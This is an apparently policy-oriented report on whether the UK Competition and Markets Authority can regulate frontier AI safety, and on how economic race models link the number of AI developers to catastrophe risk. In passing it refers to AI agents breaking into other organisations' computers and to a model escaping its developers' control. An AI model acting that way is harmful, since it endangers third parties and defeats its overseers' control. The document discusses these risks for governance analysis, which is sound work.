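Ministers cannot solve the problem through the strategic steer, because it guides how the CMA uses its functions and does not add to them. The current steer emphasises growth and does not encourage the CMA to stretch its powers towards safety.

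### How the CMA describes its remit

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has interpreted its role in much the same way. When the last government proposed in 2023 that existing regulators should apply five AI principles, the CMA responded to each one. On safety, security and robustness, it wrote that the harms it prevents are "not the type of harms commonly thought of when people think of safety", but mostly long-term, structural and economic ones, such as less innovation and higher costs. It said it looked at safety through "narrow lenses", unlike the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which oversees the safety of consumer goods. As an example, it cited two cases about whether Amazon and Google did enough to catch fake reviews.

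According to the same response, regulators could not enforce the principles directly unless Parliament put new duties on developers and other firms. Otherwise, they would have to rely on their existing duties where these overlapped with the principles. The CMA agreed that a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles could help.

Lord Harper's proposed short Act would create a duty of roughly that kind, although Parallel Parliament records that he wanted regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation. But a duty on the CMA to consider safety would not oblige OpenAI to do anything, and the CMA would still need a competition or consumer ground for its orders.

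The CMA likewise confined its review of foundation models to competition and consumer protection. In its May 2023 launch notice, it named safety, security, copyright, privacy and human rights as important issues that AI raises, but left them to government and other regulators.

Hayley Fletcher, the CMA director who led the review, gave evidence to peers that November, in the session published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Asked what problems she expected over the next three years, she described outcomes ranging from strong competition that spurred innovation and growth to ineffective competition that left consumers and the economy worse off, neither of which involved a dangerous model.

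When Baroness Harding asked where in the supply chain regulators should act, Fletcher replied that the CMA looked at the whole chain and had the powers to do so. The CMA therefore believes it can reach any company, from data centre owners to app makers, but it would question them about competition and consumer issues.

These statements date from before the digital markets rules took effect, and the CMA might put things differently after the events of 2026. The 2023 response also offers some support for the opposite case. In it, the CMA said its remedies could require firms to carry out and publish risk assessments of their algorithms, and to disclose information about AI systems to auditors, approved researchers and regulators. These requirements closely resemble what a safety regulator would ask for, but the CMA proposed them under the heading of transparency and tied them to enforcement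 in competition and consumer cases.

### Safety as a kind of quality

The best legal reply is that the CMA does not need a separate safety purpose, because safety is one of the things firms compete on. Companies that buy an AI agent want one that will not leak their secrets or delete their files. If a developer faces so little competition that it can neglect this, its customers get lower quality, a harm the Enterprise Act names. The CMA made a version of this argument in 2023, when it wrote that in markets that work well, firms have the right incentives to choose an appropriate level of security and testing, and customers can leave if a product falls short.

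Hospital mergers are good precedents because the competition authorities counted the quality of medical care both for and against them under the ordinary rules. A national tariff fixed most of the prices that NHS hospitals received, so they competed for patients mainly on quality. In 2013 the Competition Commission blocked a merger between hospital trusts in Bournemouth and Poole because patients would have lost the benefit of that rivalry. In 2017 the CMA expected a merger between two Manchester trusts to harm competition, but cleared it because it thought the improvements in patient care would outweigh the harm. Parliament ended the CMA's role in reviewing mergers between NHS trusts in 2022, but the reasoning could apply to any product whose buyers care about safety.

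Competition law would work for AI safety where the person at risk is the customer. Suppose two companies that sell coding agents want to merge, and businesses choose between the agents largely on which makes fewer destructive mistakes. The CMA could ask customers why they had switched and read internal documents about how each company responded to the other's improvements. It could then act within its remit to block the deal because the agents would get worse without that competition.

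For competition to make products safer, customers have to be able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. The CMA accepted in 2023 that consumers may be unable to judge how well a system works or how secure it is, and that it might have to step in on their behalf. It also noted that opaque algorithms make it hard for customers to discipline firms.

The argument fails when the harm falls on people other than the customer. In the hospital cases, the patients were the customers. If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital, the customer is the criminal, who is satisfied with the product, and the patients have never dealt with the developer.

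Honest customers can also prefer the less safe product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people use a model with a safeguard that costs each of them £5 a year in slow or refused requests. It prevents £1 a year of harm to each user and £50 million a year of harm to everybody else. The safeguard brings £51 million of benefit a year for £5 million of cost, so society is better off with it. But each user is £4 a year better off without it, so in a market that works perfectly, competition on quality will lead users to a developer that has dropped it.

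Some customers care about harm to other people because they can be held responsible for it. A hospital that could be fined for losing patient records will treat patient privacy as part of a product's quality. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. That liability gives those organisations a motive to demand safe products, but the committee also found that they are often less powerful than the developers and badly placed to identify the risks.

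Section 25 is not enough, even if everybody is a consumer and a catastrophe would therefore harm consumers. It governs how the CMA uses its powers but does not give it a power to make orders. The tests for making orders all ultimately concern either competition in a market or the firm's users.

The quality argument is also weak for models that nobody can buy, because a model under test has no customers who could switch to a rival. Competition authorities sometimes protect rivalry between products that are still in development, as they have with new medicines, and the CMA could do this for frontier models. But that would preserve the pressure on developers to finish first, and it would do nothing to keep a model inside its test environment.

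### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's ten gaps allow a more exact test. The table assumes that the CMA is willing to act and has designated a developer wherever it needs to, which is generous because designation would be hard.

| Gap | Could the CMA reach it? | On what ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms and risk thresholds | No | None | The CMA has no authority to decide how much risk the public should accept |
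| 2. Access to models | Partly | Information powers; tests of a designated firm | The CMA must be looking into a competition or consumer question |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Partly | Consumer law on misleading claims; audits as part of a remedy | The developer must have made a claim to consumers, or the CMA must have found a competition problem |
| 4. Training, testing, internal use and containment | No, or almost never | Possibly SMS, if training serves the designated activity | The conduct affects no users at that stage |
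| 5. Safety evidence before release | Barely | Trust and transparency | The CMA can require information for users, but cannot make release depend on its approval |
| 6. Incident reporting | Barely | Trust and transparency | Only failures that matter to users' decisions fit, so most near misses do not |
| 7. Power to stop | No | Merger and conduct powers can halt a deal or an unfair practice | Danger is not a ground for halting a model |
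| 8. Irreversible release | No | None | Open release usually helps competition |
| 9. Liability and redress | Partly | Compensation for breaches of consumer or competition law | A bystander whom a model injures is usually outside both |
| 10. Whistleblowers | Partly | Legal protection for workers who report competition or consumer matters to the CMA | A warning about dangerous training runs may be neither |

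The CMA does best where the gap is in what customers know, so verification is probably the most promising row. On 30 November Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The CMA could investigate if a developer had told British consumers something misleading on the subject, but it could not order the evaluator's full findings to be published just because MPs wanted to read them.

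Burnham told the same hearing that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. The nearest thing in competition practice is a monitoring trustee, an outside professional who checks that a firm is complying with a remedy and whose job does not extend beyond that remedy.

The expertise in testing frontier models also lies outside the CMA. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing these models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The CMA has had its own unit of data scientists and engineers since 2019, but they have worked on competition and consumer cases. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act may prevent the CMA from demanding information from developers and passing it to AISI to analyse, because it restricts the disclosure of information about businesses that the CMA has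 gathered in its work. The CMA can share some of this information for certain purposes, such as its own investigations, but a general safety assessment by AISI does not obviously qualify.

The CMA and the committee would probably disagree about the release of model weights, which is irreversible. The CMA's diversity principle favours keeping both open and closed models available, so it might see a developer that stopped publishing its weights as shutting out the smaller companies that build on them. The committee worries about the release of those same weights, particularly by Chinese developers. Both concerns are reasonable, and somebody with a duty to consider both would have to decide between them.

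### The calls for a new law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests combining targeted rules with a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention. It wants the government to explain how these measures would work with existing law. The CMA could therefore keep a role.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, it favours a single regulator with the power to set codes of practice, require transparency and punish AI providers. Obligations would grow with the risk, and the law would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. Everybody in the supply chain would have to carry out checks suited to their role. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for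 regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI.

The Conservative peer Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, also calls for a bill that covers all sectors. He quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the current approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". This argument is about what the public wants, so it would hold even if the CMA had broader statutory powers.

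The regulators who gave evidence to the Joint Committee in February were less sure. Baroness Chakrabarti asked them whether AI was like pharmaceuticals, which nobody would leave without a specialist regulator. Breeze thought it was an open question whether AI was more like medicines or more like electricity, where each sector's regulator handles the effects in its own sector. He wanted any co-ordinating body to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom.

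Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said that ministers should first fund the existing regulators properly. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, argue in *AI & Human Rights* that an Act would take time to draft and bring into force, so it could not deal with immediate risks. They also think a single regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge and impose one approach on very different industries. They add that developers keep changing their systems after release, which makes it hard to approve a finished product.

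A government-commissioned review recommended new rules for the largest digital platforms in March 2019. Parliament passed them in May 2024, and the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement in June 2026, more than seven years after the recommendation. A frontier AI law could easily take as long, which is a strong reason to use the CMA in the meantime where its powers fit. It is also a reason to start on the law soon.

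The worry about a single approach applies more to the Joint Committee's proposal, which would cover AI in workplaces, prisons and policing, than to a regulator for a handful of frontier developers. Those developers do similar work and raise similar technical questions, so one specialist body would suit them quite well. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the business committee would require a fresh assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. In principle, this answers the objection about constant updates, though much would depend on who decided what was material.

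The government has not ruled out a new law. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were examining how existing institutions needed to respond and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Both committees respond to the fear that a new law would impede growth by arguing that safeguards and growth go together. The business committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people will not adopt AI if they do not trust it. The argument about trust is plausible, but the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI could add and does not show that regulation would produce any of it. The Joint Committee says its proposals need not compromise growth where AI can be used safely, but this is closer to a hope than a finding.

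The Centre for the Governance of AI found a four-point gap between the UK and the EU in delayed and withheld models, which is some evidence on the other side. A British law for frontier developers that was narrower than the EU's could have a smaller effect on releases, or a larger one if a company decided that the British market was not worth a compulsory test.

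## Would more rivals make frontier AI more dangerous?

Section 25 of the CMA's founding Act requires it to promote competition, so whether it can stand in for a safety regulator depends partly on how more competition would affect safety. If rivalry leads frontier developers to cut corners, the CMA would increase the danger by doing its job well. Economists have built several mathematical models of an AI race, and in most of those that vary the number of developers, adding developers makes the race riskier. Other scholars and some British politicians worry more about a few companies controlling the market.

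The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Deconcentration, which means reducing the share of a market or its key inputs that a few firms hold, can add laboratories to the race and reduce what the winner gains. In the models, more laboratories make developers hurry, while a smaller reward slows them down. A competition remedy's effect on safety therefore depends on which of the two it changes more.

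### Why racing teams cut corners

Many later papers start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

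A team that trims its precautions a little gains a slightly better chance of winning. It also makes its own AI more likely to fail, but this matters only if it would have won anyway. A team with one rival expects to win half the time, and a team with four rivals expects to win a fifth of the time, so the loss a team expects from its own recklessness shrinks as more teams join the race. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the gain from recklessness does not shrink as teams join.

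The result also depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, with a ceiling of 1. If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero with two teams, but only to 60% with five.

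The exception is when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely, so extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Where skill matters less, extra teams increase the danger in this case too.

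Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. They thought that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations. This advice is hard to reconcile with the work of a competition authority, which reviews mergers to preserve rivalry.

The model leaves out most of what makes companies careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although they profit from reaching the market first. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces make drug companies pay for more of their failures. On this view, rivalry is dangerous mainly where other people bear the costs of failure.

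Frontier AI seems to be such a case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The business committee's ninth gap concerns liability, one of the protections that drug companies' customers already have.

### Gan's model of the prize and the shared danger

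In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race between AI labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose one constant share for capability research.

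A lab with a larger research share reaches the end of the period sooner, so it spends fewer months running a dangerous system but has less time to learn how to make its systems safe. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra learning from going slower matters more, so delay makes the period safer.

Two features drive the labs' choices. The first is a shared hazard, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. The second is a commercial prize for the lab that becomes market leader, on top of the value that every surviving lab has.

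Arriving first makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Gan calls the strength of this effect the contest sensitivity, here k, and sets it at 0.075 a month. At that value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. In a race between three labs, one that is a year ahead of both others wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

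Now take a lab deciding whether to spend one more month on the journey. The delay costs it the discount rate r, 0.25% a month, because it values later income less. It also loses some of its chance of the prize, which costs it k(N − 1)p/N, where N is the number of labs and p is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In return the month reduces the danger, but the lab counts only the danger from its own systems, one Nth of the industry's total. The saving across the industry must therefore be N times what the lab gives up before the lab will accept the delay. Multiplying the lab's losses by N gives the hurdle:

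Nr + k(N − 1)p

Under Gan's main assumptions, the faster the labs are going, the more danger an extra month of delay removes. A lab keeps speeding up until that reduction in danger reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

With three labs and a prize share of 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.75% (3 × 0.25%) and the contest contributes 7.5% (0.075 × 2 × 0.5). Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle falls to 0.25%, because all the labs arrive together, one of them wins the prize however fast they go, and the industry takes all of the danger into account.

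The table shows what happens as more labs join. The second column keeps the prize share, p, at 0.5. This is the simplest calculation, but it implies that the prize grows with every entrant, because p is the prize divided by the prize plus the assured value of all the labs. The third column follows Gan, who keeps the prize at three times one lab's assured value, so its share falls from 0.6 with two labs to 0.375 with five. The five-lab figure in that column comes from applying his formula, and the risk figures in the last column are his.

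| Labs | Hurdle with prize share fixed at 0.5 (% a month) | Hurdle with a fixed prize (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 81% |

The hurdle rises under both methods. The risk levels off after four labs only because the labs have no more computing power to move into research.

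Three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk from 75% to 6%, but only by reducing capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to stopping. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%. If only one lab cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%.

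These figures are illustrative, as Gan says, and they come from a single-author working paper. The 75% is an assumption he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the value of k that produces this. So the model cannot measure how dangerous today's race is, and is more useful for comparing changes to the market from the same starting point.

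The comparisons also depend on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule brings it down to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, no value of k gives the research share that Gan assumed, because labs' impatience and disregard for other labs' losses already make them go faster than that. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimate is between 5% and 10%. Those estimates are not for a takeoff at full speed, so the right number for his model is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

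Gan's main results also assume that the industry's total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each of five labs carries a fifth of it. He also tries assuming that every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. The hurdle then rises from 7.5% for two labs to a peak of 8.3% for three, and falls to 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each of five labs races no harder than each of two. But a catastrophe can start in five places instead of two, and total risk still rises with each added lab in all the cases he calculated, from one lab to five. He does not claim that this would hold in general.

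### What other race models add

A new lab in Gan's model arrives with its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) Each firm has to divide its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. This resembles breaking up an existing developer, while Gan's version resembles a new company entering the market. In both models more rivals mean more danger, which makes that conclusion more convincing than either set of assumptions would alone.

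They also identify a critical market size, above which firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, rather than positive as it is in smaller markets. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

In the Chicago model, whether more resources improve safety depends on the same threshold. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they have enough to spend on both speed and safety, but in a crowded market it makes the outcome more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Under this model, whether the CMA's principle of access to inputs is good for safety would depend on how crowded the market already is.

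*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result, but it studies only two firms, so it cannot show what effect a third would have. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment and can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

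Whether two self-interested firms hold back depends mainly on the size of that risk. They race when it is low, but racing is no longer stable when it is high, and the leader then waits for either safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be stable, so two identical pairs of firms could behave quite differently.

As an invented example, suppose safety advances at 40% of the firms' top speed, and a year of joint progress at top speed raises each firm's profits by 10%. Racing then adds about 6 percentage points a year to profit growth compared with keeping level with safety. The two firms together do better by holding back only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 6% a year. Even then, each may be tempted to move faster than the other.

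Secrecy makes that temptation stronger. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that the danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. The results differ because teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only lead them to cut more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so each can respond when it sees that the other has slowed. This seems closer to how real developers behave, since they revise their plans constantly.

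Researchers have begun to test ideas like these in experiments with simple games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links risky choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and how the first round went. The experimenters never varied the number of rivals, and these findings came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered tests. The results therefore provide little evidence about deconcentration, though it remains possible that a remedy that helped a lagging developer keep up would make it less reckless.

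### The case against concentration

The opposing case begins with why the market might end up with very few firms. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that training a leading model is very expensive while serving one more customer costs very little. A company's average cost therefore keeps falling as it grows, which is the classic condition for a natural monopoly. Talent, data and computing power are also scarce, and the first firm to enter has further advantages. They add that firms with such general products compete for more than one market, and that "in the limit, they may compete for the entire economy".

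One danger is that the companies come to control their regulators. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" in February 2024, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law. Critics of the recent calls to slow AI down have revived the argument in 2026, warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

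Britain has its own reason to take capture seriously, because AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. If one of five frontier developers refuses to cooperate, AISI can still learn a lot from the others, but if the only developer refuses, AISI has nothing to test at the frontier. This favours having more developers even if each is no more careful than a monopolist would be.

A related worry, raised by the Lords committee, is that the UK will come to rely on overseas companies for a critical technology. The committee recommended more support for AI start-ups, more computing infrastructure and a study of whether the state should have its own large language model. In 2026 the US government showed how such reliance can hurt the UK when it stopped AISI from seeing the newest American models. More rivals would not have helped then if they had all been American.

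The committee wanted both open competition and some binding safety rules, so people who treat the two as opposed cannot easily cite it in support. It thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated, but it did not rule out catastrophe, and it called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models. It assessed the risks more than two years before AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, so that part of its report is now more out of date than the part about dependence.

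Concentration also means that one error or weakness could disrupt banks and hospitals together if they all use the same few models. Vipra and Korinek count this as a harm of concentration, along with high prices and economic inequality. They propose that competition authorities keep the market open to challengers and that regulators treat the leading developers rather like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and reliability. Such regulation is needed because a company with few rivals does not have to worry much about customers leaving.

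The antimonopoly school of American lawyers goes further. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that the AI industry is concentrated at several levels, from chips and cloud computing to the models themselves. They want governments to use the tools they have long applied to railways, telephone networks and other utilities, including duties to serve all customers on equal terms and rules that keep a company out of neighbouring businesses. They also favour public provision of AI resources, so that access does not depend entirely on private firms. They are concerned with who holds power over a basic technology, so even a very careful monopolist would worry them.

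Three years on, the forecast of natural monopoly has not come true at the frontier. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023, but in 2026 it has several large rivals with comparable models. No company yet controls the market, which weakens the most direct version of the argument. The concern about suppliers is less affected, because a handful of companies provide the computing power that all the developers need.

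Vipra and Korinek advocate competition, but they accept that developers may take better account of safety risks in a concentrated market, because competitive pressure might lead them to release products faster and spend less on safety research. In Gan's formula, the contest term disappears when there is only one lab, leaving only the discount rate, so a monopolist is as cautious as three labs under a common rule.

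That is a reason to use the model carefully, and hardly an argument for monopoly. The labs in Gan's model count only their own future value, so a monopolist would weigh a catastrophe that killed millions of people only as the loss of its business. Worried customers and employees would also have no rival to go to. A monopolist has fewer reasons to hurry, but it might not use the extra time well.

### More rivals and a smaller prize

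Part of the disagreement is about which harms to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the concentration of power as a harm that AI may cause, and lists race dynamics separately, as something that makes every other risk more likely. The race models include only one kind of disaster, which ends the game for everybody. They leave out capture, dependence, abuse of power and high prices. Someone could believe every number in Gan's table and still want more developers, because they think permanent rule by one company would also be a disaster.

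A second disagreement is easier to settle, because the two sides often mean different things by concentration. In race models that vary the number of labs, having more labs is worse. The antimonopoly writers also object to the size of the winner's reward, and Gan's model supports them on this. When he lowers the prize share from 0.5 to 0.25 for three labs, they devote 8.4% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 48.7%. When he raises it to 0.75, they devote the maximum 95%, and the risk rises to 81%.

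Halving the prize share therefore reduces the risk to 49%, slightly lower than the 53% that results from removing one of the three labs. Making the contest half as decisive has the same effect as halving the prize share, because the formula multiplies k by p. A smaller prize means that the leader's advantage over the others is worth less, not that the industry is smaller.

The prize share is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and all the labs' assured value. At the start, the prize is worth three times one lab's assured value. Halving the share to 0.25 requires either cutting the prize by two thirds, so that it equals one lab's assured value, or tripling every lab's assured value. A lab with a secure business has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain by gambling.

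If both changes happen together, the smaller prize can outweigh the effect of adding labs. With four labs instead of three and half the contest sensitivity, the hurdle is 5.8%, well below the 8.3% for three labs in the original contest. With five labs it is still only 6.9%. The conclusion also holds if each lab brings its own danger. Under Gan's formula for that case, four labs in the less sensitive contest would face a total risk of at most about 59%, compared with 75% at the start. Deconcentration could, in principle, add developers and still make the race safer if it reduced the reward for winning enough.

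Other writers have proposed shrinking the reward directly. A windfall clause is a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits from AI with the rest of society. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the idea using Armstrong's game. Taxes could have a similar effect. A competition authority cannot levy taxes, but its rules can make a dominant position less profitable.

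Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of a common rule, however many there were, if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also raise the danger for everyone in the same way, so each would count the whole danger instead of its own fraction. Removing the contest while labs kept their findings private would leave the risk at 12%, twice as high as under the rule.

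This result applies to perfect openness, and real openness would be partial. A lab that published after six months would have a six-month lead. A lab that withheld some of its research would have a reason to race with that part. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out.

His proposal concerns publishing research results, not releasing model weights, which is the issue that troubles the business committee. The catastrophe he has in mind is a system that escapes its developers' control. His model does not include criminals or hostile states who use what the labs publish, and for those dangers publishing everything could easily be worse than secrecy. It is also hard to imagine the CMA ordering developers to give away all their research, which is a much bigger demand than fair access to a firm's products.

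### What a competition remedy would change

The remedies that the CMA has used or considered in digital markets mostly open up distribution by making it easier to switch provider, giving users a choice of service, or stopping a company from favouring its own products. Few people expect the CMA to split up a laboratory. The next table sets out how different remedies would work through Gan's formula. Gan does not analyse the CMA's powers, so the classification is an inference from the model.

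| Remedy | What it would change | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Easier switching between AI services | A head start decides less, so k falls | Slower |
| Ending a default or bundle that ties customers to one firm | Some of the incumbents' assured value becomes part of the prize, so p rises | Faster, at least at first |
| Guaranteed access to cloud computing or app stores for smaller developers | Weaker labs have more to lose, so p falls, but more of them may survive, so N rises | Unclear |
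| Blocking a merger between laboratories | N stays higher | Faster |
| Splitting up a laboratory | N rises and each part has less computing power | Faster |

Easier switching seems most likely to help. Gan says that a head start may not decide who leads, because customers can switch to a later model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar view with a different model, in which two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market. When that advantage is large, both firms may release too soon, although they would make more money between them by waiting. The advantage has several sources, including user data that improves the product and the difficulty of changing provider once an assistant has learned a person's habits.

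They also find that the danger grows as the firms' technologies become more alike. If one system turns out to be safe, a similar one probably is too, so a firm that waited would lose customers to a rival that did not. The CMA's diversity principle might therefore improve safety somewhat, but the CMA has never defended it on those grounds. Choi and colleagues note that several competition authorities, including the CMA, have published reports on foundation models without systematically examining how competition and safety affect each other.

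In their model, competition can also delay release. A firm may wait for its rival to discover whether the technology is safe, so too few firms release it. This happens when a firm learns little from testing before release and the two systems are very similar. They doubt that governments have many ways to reduce first-mover advantages, and they think direct rules on risk may be necessary. That is an argument for a frontier AI law rather than for using competition law as a substitute.

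Opening up defaults and bundles is harder to judge. If a company's assistant comes with every office computer, the customers it can rely on are part of its assured value. A remedy that frees those customers lets every developer compete for them. If this moved a third of the three labs' assured value into the prize, the prize share would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and the hurdle from 8.3% to nearly 10.8%, about the same as adding a fourth lab. The labs would then race at full capacity.

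What happens to customers after the remedy releases them matters more. If they are soon tied to whichever developer wins them, the remedy increases the reward for speed. A head start matters less if customers can keep switching, because the developer that wins them cannot be sure of keeping them. In the same example, halving the contest sensitivity lowers the hurdle to about 5.8%, below its starting level. For safety, a remedy that lets people take their data and settings with them at any time looks better than one that asks them to choose a new default once.

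All these effects would be small if they were confined to Britain, because frontier developers compete for customers around the world. If Britain accounted for 4% of the prize (an invented figure) and a CMA remedy halved the British part, the hurdle would fall from 8.25% to about 8.17%. A remedy that made the race worse would be equally hard to notice. Developers' behaviour would change much only if other countries copied the CMA, or if companies applied its rules everywhere, as Google did with publishers.

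Merger control is different, because the CMA can stop an entire worldwide deal. If two of three leading laboratories wanted to merge, the race models generally imply that the merger would reduce risk. In Gan's calculations, going from three labs to two cuts the risk from 75% to 53%, though he assumes that each lab's computing power stays the same, and a merged company would have more of it. The CMA would probably find that the same deal would result in a substantial lessening of competition. The hospital cases suggest that it could count better safety in the merger's favour if the labs' customers benefited, but not if only other people did.

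Partnerships raise a similar difficulty. An investor with stakes in two developers cares less which one wins, so its influence may make them less hostile to each other. In the Oxford model, lower enmity makes both teams more careful. But a competition authority that found evidence of this influence, for example in board minutes, would treat it as a sign that the two companies had stopped competing properly.

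## The case for attaching safety conditions to competition remedies

The CMA cannot order a developer to make its models safer purely for safety's sake, and the race models suggest that some of its ordinary remedies would make developers rush. But the CMA has considerable freedom in drafting the terms of a remedy. When it makes a company open its software to rivals, or accepts promises in return for clearing a merger, it could include a safety condition, which is a term requiring the firm to act on the safety of its AI systems. Anyone who wants binding rules soon has reason to like this idea, because the CMA already has the power to impose the remedy.

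As with all its powers, the CMA can attach a safety condition only if the condition helps solve a competition or consumer problem, unless ministers change what a competition case may take into account.

### An idea with few authors

Scholars have written a lot about competition law and AI safety, but hardly anyone has proposed attaching safety conditions to competition remedies, and apparently nobody has worked out how the CMA could do it. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined how AI companies could cooperate in fourteen ways, from exchanging information to setting common standards, without breaking European Union competition law. They referred only occasionally to Britain. They wanted to stop competition law getting in the way of safety, and expressly took no position on whether it helps or hinders AI governance overall. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration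 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes a similar argument about the United States, where he wants legislation and official guidance to reassure laboratories that they may test each other's models and share incident reports.

*Compute and Antitrust* (2023), by Belfield and a co-author, argues that competition authorities should pay more attention to computing power. Chips and data centres are easier to measure than talent or data, and authorities can order a company to share or sell them. A remedy that made a cloud company rent capacity to smaller developers could naturally include a safety condition, such as requiring the cloud company to report any training run above a certain size. The paper does not suggest this, but its point about measurement explains why it might work.

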